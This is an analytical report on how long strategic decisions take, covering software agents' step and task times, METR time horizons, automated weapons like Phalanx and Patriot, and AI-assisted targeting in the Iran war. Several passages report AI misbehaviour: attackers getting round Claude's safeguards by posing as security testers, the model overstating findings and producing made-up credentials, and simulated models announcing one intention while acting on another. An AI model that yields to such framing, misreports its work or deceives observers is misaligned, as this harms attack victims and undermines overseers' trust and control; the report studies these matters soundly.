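# How long strategic decisions take: from automated agents to international norms

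## What a decision cycle is and how its length is measured

States and their automated systems make decisions over very different lengths of time. An automated system can respond to an event in a tenth of a second, while governments may need ten years to agree on an international rule, which is about three billion times as long. Missile warning, the investigation of cyberattacks, intelligence assessments and economic sanctions all fall between these extremes, and a government may have several of them running at once in a crisis.

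To compare such processes on one scale, this report times the decision cycle in each. The cycle runs from the event that calls for a decision to the first news of the resulting action's effect. It has six stages. A person or sensor detects the event; a person or program assesses it, chooses a response, obtains authority for it and acts; and news of the effect comes back. The stages can differ greatly in length, and different people may be responsible for each.

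### Boyd's loop

The best-known version of the cycle is the OODA loop, short for observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, began to describe combat as a repetition of these steps in the early 1970s. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed. The loop has no separate step for authorisation, perhaps because Boyd started from air combat, where a pilot doesn't need permission for each turn. In a government, authorisation can be the slowest step.

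Boyd cared about duration because an opponent has a cycle too. One of the charts in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2017) recommends operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better, getting inside their loop, so that events change before they can form an accurate picture of them. Many readers took this only as advice to be fast. The foreword to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), a collection of Boyd's lectures and slides, calls that a misreading. One of the slides recommends both compressing your own time and stretching out the adversary's, but the popular version leaves out the stretching. A side can therefore gain by confusing its opponent into a longer cycle, even if its own gets no shorter.

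A more basic objection is that organisations do not go through the loop one step at a time. The British officer Jim Storr noted that an army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so its loop should last at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster than that. They observed and acted continuously and made decisions only occasionally. Adding up the lengths of the stages therefore overstates the length of the cycle wherever the stages overlap.

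There are also alternatives to Boyd's loop. Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* mentions a critique–explore–compare–adapt loop and an Australian proposal that runs act, sense, decide, adapt. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes the US Army's framework for command as planning, preparing, executing and continuously assessing. These schemes overlap a good deal, but Boyd's begins with observation, the Army's with planning and the Australian one with action. Since a cycle has no natural beginning, anyone timing it has to choose where to start.

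### Where the clock starts and stops

An invented incident shows how much the cut matters.

| Time | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A drone crosses the fence of a naval base | The event |
| 14:04 | Radar picks it up | Detect |
| 14:08 | The duty officer concludes that it is hostile | Assess |
| 14:09 | The duty officer settles on jamming and asks the base commander for permission | Choose |
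| 14:12 | The commander agrees | Authorise |
| 14:13 | The jammer comes on | Act |
| 14:20 | A patrol reports the drone on the ground | See the effect |

The jammer's manufacturer could advertise a response time of one minute, counting from the order to when the jammer comes on. The base could report eight minutes, counting from radar contact to the commander's decision. An inspector who counts from the fence to the patrol's report gets twenty. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw them in separate documents might think they described different bases.

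Real cases have the same ambiguity. *A Structuration Approach to Theorizing Cybersecurity Practice* (Aktaruzzaman, Ahmad and Maynard, 2026) describes an incident at an Australian bank. An intruder began running cryptocurrency-mining software on one of the bank's cloud systems at 09:00. Automatic detection rules fired at 09:02, the bank's systems had contained the intrusion by 09:05, and by 09:20 they had rebuilt the environment and restored service. The paper calls this a 20-minute response, but a bank that published only its time from detection to containment would report three minutes.

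Starting the clock at detection is convenient because detection usually leaves a time stamp, whereas investigators often have to reconstruct when the event happened. But this omits the delay before detection, so organisations that are slow to notice events look faster than they are. If the radar in the invented case had taken an hour to find the drone, the base could still have reported eight minutes.

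Research on automated driving has the same problem at the scale of seconds. When a partly automated car meets a situation it cannot handle, it asks the driver to take over, and researchers measure how long the driver needs. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found two definitions of when this interval ends. Some researchers end it when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others end it at the first deliberate input, generally turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues used deliberate input and excluded studies that defined the interval differently, because the time drivers take to get their hands back in place hardly varies between situations and seems to be mostly reflex.

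### Averages and long tails

Even when the start and end points of a decision are agreed, an average time can mislead. One earlier meta-analysis that Liang and colleagues cite put the average takeover time at 2.72 seconds, but the means of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. The setting may also matter. Reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, give an average of only 1.14 seconds.

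Drivers' times are also skewed, with most near the fast end and a minority far longer. A car that allowed everyone the average time would therefore hand control to some people before they were ready. The durations of slower processes are probably skewed in the same way, since a duration cannot fall below zero and has no fixed upper limit. For example, the average time to agree a treaty is a poor guide to the risk that a particular treaty will take much longer, and it leaves out negotiations that never finished.

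### The time needed and the time available

A cycle is different from a decision window, which is the time a decision-maker has before an option disappears. Suppose the drone was heading for the base's fuel tanks and reached them at 14:10. The window was then ten minutes long, and the radar used four of those minutes before anyone knew there was a decision to make. The jammer came on three minutes too late, which no one could have predicted from either the manufacturer's figure of one minute or the base's figure of eight.

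Driving researchers distinguish takeover time, which is how long the driver needs, from the time budget, which is how long the car allows. Drivers with longer budgets generally take longer to respond and drive better when they do. Past some point the extra time stops helping, and Liang and colleagues say outcomes get worse once the budget is unnecessarily long, partly because a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They propose predicting how long the particular driver will need and adding a buffer.

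This makes published durations even harder to reuse. A duration recorded under a generous deadline may overstate how long the same people would need in an emergency. But a shorter deadline may also reduce the quality of their decisions, since the hurried drivers performed worse.

### How fast people are

Human reaction time is a baseline for comparing all the other durations. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the monitor and the mouse. Other large studies report averages of 233 to 397 milliseconds. Equipment can add up to 100 milliseconds, which may account for part of that range, so even the measured length of a simple reaction depends on where timing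 starts and stops.

Having to choose makes people slower. In a companion experiment, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice*, had 1,466 adults press one button for a blue letter P and the other button for anything else. Participants pressed the wrong button about 6.5% of the time, and the average response time rose to 550 milliseconds. That is roughly the minimum time for the simplest possible decision, made by someone who is already looking at the screen and knows both permitted answers.

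Most decisions of state require reading first. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) estimates from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300, and read aloud at 183. At the average silent rate, a 60-word alert takes about 15 seconds to read and a 1,000-word brief a little over four minutes, not counting time to think about what to do. A program that completes a step every tenth of a second could take about 150 steps while its supervisor read the alert.

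### In the loop and on the loop

These figures matter for two ways of supervising a machine. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, which adds that person's time to every cycle. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. This adds no time to the cycle, but the person has to notice, understand and intervene before the system acts. If the system leaves only two or three seconds for that, the person may have little practical ability to stop it.

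US military policy links the looser arrangement to speed. An earlier version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, let the Department of Defense use human-supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as the weapons did not select people as targets. The 2023 version, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers weapons with a human on the loop.

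*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) says that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though it is commonly believed to. The Department of Defense's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this phrase does not specify when the judgement takes place. Terms are used even more loosely outside the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026 while an update of the directive was pending, says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate related terms.

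The judgement can also come earlier. Sam White (2026) of the US Army War College argues that military AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line from prediction to action. A system estimates what an adversary will do and acts once its confidence passes a preset threshold. People still decide, but they do so when they set the threshold, an arrangement White calls "humans-before-the-loop". Timing the cycle leaves out that decision, though it may have taken a staff months.

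People and AI can share the work within a decision cycle, and speed need not be the only basis for dividing it. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose giving AI the functions that depend on speed and keeping judgement and authority with people. Madison and colleagues draw on a scheme that divides work according to the time available, the complexity of the task and the certainty of the information.

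### Three tempo classes

Duration and the place of human decisions together give three rough groups, or tempo classes:

- **Machine-speed** cycles finish without a human decision inside them, usually in under a minute.
- **Operational** cycles are those in which trained people decide under set procedures, usually in minutes to weeks.
- **Deliberative** cycles are those in which institutions must agree on a judgement or a rule, usually in weeks to years.

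The boundaries are a convention. The one-minute line has some basis in the human figures, since an average adult can read about 240 words in a minute but has no time left to do anything else. The line between operational and deliberative has no comparable basis, and a decision that takes three weeks could fall on either side.

Other authors divide cycle lengths differently. STARC, a model of cybersecurity practice proposed by Aktaruzzaman and colleagues, has fast cycles of minutes to hours, moderate cycles of hours to days and slow cycles of months to years. In this report, the fast and moderate cycles would count as operational and the slow ones as deliberative. STARC has no separate class for cycles under a minute, which suits the study of how banks organise their security but would be awkward for software that acts in a fraction of a second.

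Their cases do give a reason to look beyond duration. The Australian bank's response was fully automatic. An Indonesian bank relies on analysts, who have 15 minutes to detect an incident and another 15 to escalate it, and a Malaysian bank's quick response ends with people convening a committee. Aktaruzzaman and colleagues describe the Malaysian arrangement as a different process rather than a slower version of the Australian one. That seems right, because faster computers would shorten the Australian response but do little to shorten the Malaysian one. The two criteria can also conflict. The Australian response took 20 minutes, which is an operational length, but nobody made a decision during it. In such cases the place of the human decision is the better guide, because it determines whether anyone has a chance to intervene.

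Some processes belong to more than one class. The Australian bank's detection rules work automatically, its staff rewrite them within hours or days when a new threat appears, and the charter that authorises the staff to do so stays the same for years. In nuclear early warning, sensors send data at machine speed to people who must then decide what it means.

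## Software agents: fast steps, longer tasks

A software agent is a program that works on a task by choosing and carrying out actions without a person directing each one. Many current agents rely on a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such an agent usually takes a few seconds to complete a single step, but a whole task can take hours.

### The loop and its timing

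The agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the record of what has been done so far, then writes some reasoning and an instruction to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and the model starts again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another instruction. *SPORK* (2026) explains that the tool cannot start until the model has finished writing the instruction, and that the model cannot continue until the result arrives. Unlike the six-stage cycle described earlier, the basic loop has no stage for authorisation, so a designer who wants a person to approve actions has to add a pause.

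The time for one step is therefore a simple sum, using the components that *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) sets out:

step time = delay before the first token + (tokens written ÷ tokens per second) + tool time

*Held While Waiting* (2026) measured the wait for the model's response over 3,549 steps. The median was 2.74 seconds with one software framework and 2.59 with another, and 90% of waits fell between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. Each wait included a fixed delay of about one second, plus about 19 milliseconds for each token the model wrote. Records ranged from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and longer ones did not increase the wait.

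The models in that study wrote only about 100 tokens per step. A large reasoning model may write thousands before choosing an action. At the same rate, 3,000 tokens would take about a minute, and 10,000 would take more than three minutes. Larger models also generally write each token more slowly on the same hardware.

Tool time varies far more. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed, tool calls took 16.8 seconds on average, but few were close to that average. With Claude, Anthropic's AI model, 70% of calls finished in under a second, while the 4.9% that ran for more than a minute accounted for 92% of all tool time. *SPORK* found a similar pattern in web browsing, where the median call took 1.19 seconds but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

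A faster model shortens only part of the work. *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed coding tasks with a median length of 8.1 minutes, and the model accounted for 40–45% of that time. Starting up the software and running tools took the rest. Doubling the model's speed would have shortened those tasks by about a fifth. The split varies by application. In one automated research system covered by *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), running the experiments took 90% of the time.

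### What really acts in under a second

An agent that waits 2.6 seconds for its model is slower than a person choosing between two buttons, which takes about half a second.

The systems that reliably act in a fraction of a second are simpler than language models. A fixed rule, such as one that blocks an account after ten failed logins, needs only a comparison. Trading programs can respond to a price in millionths of a second, fast enough to trigger one another's trades before anyone notices. Small trained models, such as those that steer a drone or flag a suspicious card payment, can also be very fast because they compute their whole answer in one pass through a small network. A language model needs a pass through a much larger network for every token. It can still give a very short answer in under a second, but it takes longer when it reasons at length or waits for tools. The faster systems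 can handle only the kinds of situations their designers prepared them for.

Where the computation runs also affects speed. In *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University compares AI in remote data centres, AI on a drone or ship, and AI built into a weapon's hardware. Moving the computation closer to the action removes network delays but makes oversight harder, and nobody can correct an embedded system's errors mid-mission. Marwala writes that algorithms now compress hours of deliberation into seconds or even milliseconds, but gives no measurements. Judging by the figures above, milliseconds seem realistic for small models but not for an agent that reasons in text.

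### Steps, tasks and parallel agents

How fast agents work depends on the time per step, the number of steps in a task and the number of agents working in parallel. If each step takes 5 seconds, a task of 200 steps takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If ten of those steps also wait two minutes each for a tool, the total rises to about 37 minutes.

Suppose a hundred such agents work at once, each on its own 17-minute task. Together they make 20 decisions a second, and 20,000 by the time they finish. But each agent still needs 5 seconds to respond to a new event, and each task still takes 17 minutes. Extra agents shorten a task only if it divides into independent parts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives examples of tasks that do and don't divide this way. Many agents can search a huge text at once, but debugging a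 complex system is hard to divide because each fix reveals new problems.

The number of agents strongly affects how hard they are to supervise. If a person had to approve every one of those 20 decisions a second, and each came with a 60-word summary that takes 15 seconds to read, the work would occupy 300 people and leave them no time to think about what they had read. One person following a single agent that takes a step every 5 seconds would have to skim the summaries.

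Parallel work is already common at the companies that build these systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. More researchers were also running four or more agents at once.

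### The 2025 espionage campaign

People can approve a few important steps and leave the rest to agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group worked this way when it used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards partly by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

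Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second, then corrected this the next day. Even the lower rate is too high for one agent that waits two or three seconds for each model response, so several agents were probably working at once. This fits Anthropic's description of groups of agents pursuing multiple targets in parallel.

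People still chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, extracting data from a database took the model two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

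The individual steps thus ran at machine speed, but the campaign was operational because it needed a person's approval to continue past certain points. Those approvals took up little of the campaign's time. The attackers also had to check the model's output, which frequently overstated its findings and sometimes included made-up results, such as credentials that did not work.

The 80–90% figure is uncertain because Anthropic inferred it from activity patterns and could see only the attackers' use of its own model. It also measures the amount of work rather than its importance, and a two-minute decision to attack may matter more than hours of scanning. Anthropic responded much more slowly than the agents acted, taking ten days to map the full extent of the operation while banning accounts as it found them.

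### How long a task agents can finish

If agents can finish longer tasks unaided, more steps can pass between one human decision and the next. METR's main measure of task length is the time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve that relates this time to an agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It describes how difficult the work is for people, not how long the agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

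The horizon has grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put it at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

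If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 40-hour task takes it eight hours. At 5 seconds a step, it takes nearly 6,000 steps without a human decision.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours.

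Agents also do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, most of which are self-contained and have results that a program can check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for its own research work. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise may not be due to greater capability alone. The estimated success rate also varied with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

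In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. One extrapolation from benchmark scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which puts that estimate at about 12 minutes. Both figures are for an 80% success rate, a much stricter standard than METR's 50%, so the shorter estimate does not directly contradict the working-week figure. But someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised probably needs a success rate of at least 80%, so they may find the shorter estimate more useful.

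AI models are particularly weak at judgement. One task in METR's November update had models design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Decisions of state are more like these tasks than like fixing software, because there is often no quick way to check whether a choice was right.

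### Models as strategists

In *AI as Strategist*, Michael Mazarr (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, explored what might happen if governments used agents for strategy anyway. He had Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini respond to one another's moves in a series of strategic scenarios and then discuss the lessons. The exercises suggested a future in which agents trade "dozens of moves a day" in search of an advantage. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could get drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. Mazarr fears that leaders could end up as helpless observers, but he calls the evidence "admittedly anecdotal" because it comes from a small number of queries, scenarios and models.

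Dozens of moves a day is also slow by the standards of this section. Two dozen is one an hour, and six dozen is one every 20 minutes. A duty officer could read a short brief on each move, although a cabinet could not meet about every one. At that pace, leaders might lose control more because they are afraid to pause while a rival's agents continue than because they cannot read fast enough. Mazarr also imagines leaders who are afraid to take back control.

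Observers may not be able to understand agents' moves just by following them. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* describes a simulation in which models could announce one intention and then act on another, and they did attempt deception. To know what the models were planning, an observer would also have had to read their reasoning, which came to some 760,000 words across the study, or about 53 hours of reading at an average adult's speed.

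## Automatic weapons and AI-assisted targeting

Weapons that fire without waiting for a human decision are much older than AI agents. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences, went into production in 1978. According to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the gun automatically searches for threats, detects and evaluates them, tracks and fires at them, checks whether it has destroyed them and stops firing. The crew authorises this beforehand by switching on the automatic mode.

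### How long a ship has

The decision window is the distance at which the ship detects the missile divided by the missile's speed. A missile detected 6 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, reaches the ship in 20 seconds. The gun has less time than that, because the wreckage of a missile destroyed very close to the ship can still hit the ship. If the gun has to stop the missile at least a kilometre away, it has about 17 seconds. If the missile is travelling at 900 metres a second, it has less than six seconds.

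An operator with 17 seconds to respond can easily press a button in time, but would need nearly all of those seconds to read a 60-word alert. If four missiles arrive together, a single operator has about four seconds for each. Missiles that fly just above the waves are hard to detect sooner because they stay below the horizon until they are close. A ship that required human approval for every shot would therefore often fire too late.

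A battery defending against ballistic missiles has more time. Slides from a course on the US Army's Patriot system, published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. The battery can use only the part of that time between when its radar detects the missile and the last moment an interceptor can still reach it.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist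 who worked on Patriot for decades, thinks the apparent success made the Army too trusting.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

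The operators had little information. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault and did not respond. Coalition aircraft also used a second code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators had no wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fit them.

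The inquiry concluded that if the operators had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That was reasonable against a real missile, since waiting could have killed them. More time would have helped in this case only because it would have brought new information.

Commanders then tried to add a check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Later in the war, interference produced a false missile track on a battery's radar. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding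 the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight bias.

It is less clear how automatic the Tornado engagement was. According to the British summary, the operators launched the missile, but the MIT slides list both shoot-downs as believed to have happened in automatic mode. The operators could have prevented the first shot in either mode, but they had no good reason to doubt what the screen showed.

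The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas and almost certainly destroyed every one. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile, so even a very small error rate could lead Patriot to shoot down a friendly aircraft. The board considered the largely automatic procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to that war, and recommended more operator control.

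Having an operator present was not enough either. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) writes that the Army left people to handle whatever the automation could not, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An Army inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

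### Planned strikes

Most air strikes are much slower. US and allied air forces plan them in an air tasking cycle, which takes roughly three days. Planners turn the commander's aims into a list of targets, choose weapons and aircraft for each, and write an order that assigns the missions. Crews then prepare and fly them, and analysts assess the damage. Each order covers one day, and the cycles overlap. While crews fly today's missions, one group of planners writes tomorrow's order and another chooses targets for the day after. An air force can therefore strike hundreds of targets every day even though each takes about three days to go through the cycle.

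Some targets must be attacked faster than that. A mobile missile launcher, for example, may fire and drive away within minutes. For these targets, staff find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and get approval while aircraft are already in the air or on alert. This can take minutes to hours. Much of the time saved comes from work done beforehand, such as arming the aircraft and agreeing the rules for attacking.

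The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, speeds up both kinds of work. Officers previously logged targets in spreadsheets, presented them in slides and sent written analysis to commanders in separate documents, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* (Feldstein, 2026). Maven puts all this in one program. It combines intelligence from many sources, ranks targets, generates coordinates, recommends weapons and drafts legal justifications. Anthropic's Claude is part of the system. Commanders still give final approval.

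Descriptions of the time saved vary widely. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the Pentagon's AI and data systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that synchronising targeting across the Middle East now takes hours instead of weeks. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes hours or days of work condensed into minutes. These figures probably cover different parts of the targeting cycle, but Stanley does not specify when his measurements start or end. The whole cycle cannot take seconds for a distant target, because a Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometres an hour and needs more than an hour to travel 1,000 kilometres.

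It also matters which steps disappear. Copying coordinates from one spreadsheet to another takes time but involves no judgement, and removing that step may even prevent mistakes. Feldstein points out that other pauses were deliberate, such as a required sign-off before a target moved to the next phase.

### The school in Minab

The United States used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Feldstein reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by the ceasefire.

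One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab during morning lessons. According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a later estimate of 120 children killed.

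In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's sources agreed. US military databases still listed the site as part of a base, and officers reportedly created the coordinates without checking them against current images.

By September, the press was reporting that Pentagon investigators also blamed excessive reliance on AI. According to a Chinese account of this reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied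 that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

These explanations are compatible. People made the original error and failed to pass on the correction, and other people then assumed that software would catch the error. It is unclear how much speed contributed, since none of these accounts gives the time anyone spent reviewing this target. Semafor notes that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Ten more minutes with the same database entry would probably have changed nothing, and a minimum review time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to compare the images.

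The evidence also comes largely from unnamed officials. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were pressing for the investigation's results.

### Targets per day and time per target

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours works out at one every 86 seconds, but that does not mean that anyone had only 86 seconds to judge each of them. If reviewers work in parallel and each target needs one of them, then:

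time per target = number of reviewers × period ÷ number of targets

The table applies this to three rates, assuming that the reviewers' posts are staffed around the clock.

| Rate | 1 reviewer | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 5,000 targets a day | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 targets an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 6 minutes |

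All three rates come from real claims or goals. The first is roughly the rate on the opening day in Iran. Feldstein quotes a book on Maven that puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets a day. The Army, which had been identifying 55 targets a day, has separately named 5,000 as a future possibility, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*.

The Pentagon set the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour in 2024. Feldstein describes this as one decision every 72 seconds, which is correct only for each person when 20 people work at once. By 2020, 20 soldiers using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If a hundredth of the staff does the same volume of work, each target gets a hundredth of the human time. Some of the lost time was clerical, but published figures do not show how much.

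The opening day of a war is a particularly bad guide to the time spent on each target. Planners had probably chosen many of the 1,000 targets well in advance, so they could have spread the judgements over months. Minab shows the opposite danger, that a judgement can be years old by the time someone acts on it.

Feldstein writes that Israeli personnel sometimes had as little as 20 seconds to authorise a target in Gaza proposed by Lavender, a program that identified suspected militants, and that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. A ship's crew facing a missile may also have 20 seconds, but their time is limited by how soon the missile will arrive. The Israeli military could have given its reviewers longer, though it would have had to carry out fewer strikes or use more staff.

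### Does the slower side lose?

The argument for speed is close to Boyd's. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*). Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first week of the war, by Feldstein's count, so destroying a launcher an hour earlier could save lives. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges policymakers to pay urgent attention to the risks but accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy in weapons.

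Critics reply that approval means little if the reviewer has no time to disagree. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and elsewhere (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time to intervene. Feldstein, one of the witnesses, had argued in May that giving officers about 70 seconds to decide biases them towards approval even when confidence is low. In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for a moratorium until, among other things, the speed and scale of such systems are "within the cognitive capacities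 of users".

In an interview with Task & Purpose, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the process leading to a strike from AI that controls it. The distinction is sensible, but a formal approval step does not settle which kind a system is. If reviewers almost never reject the software's proposals, or have no independent information for judging them, the software is effectively making the choice.

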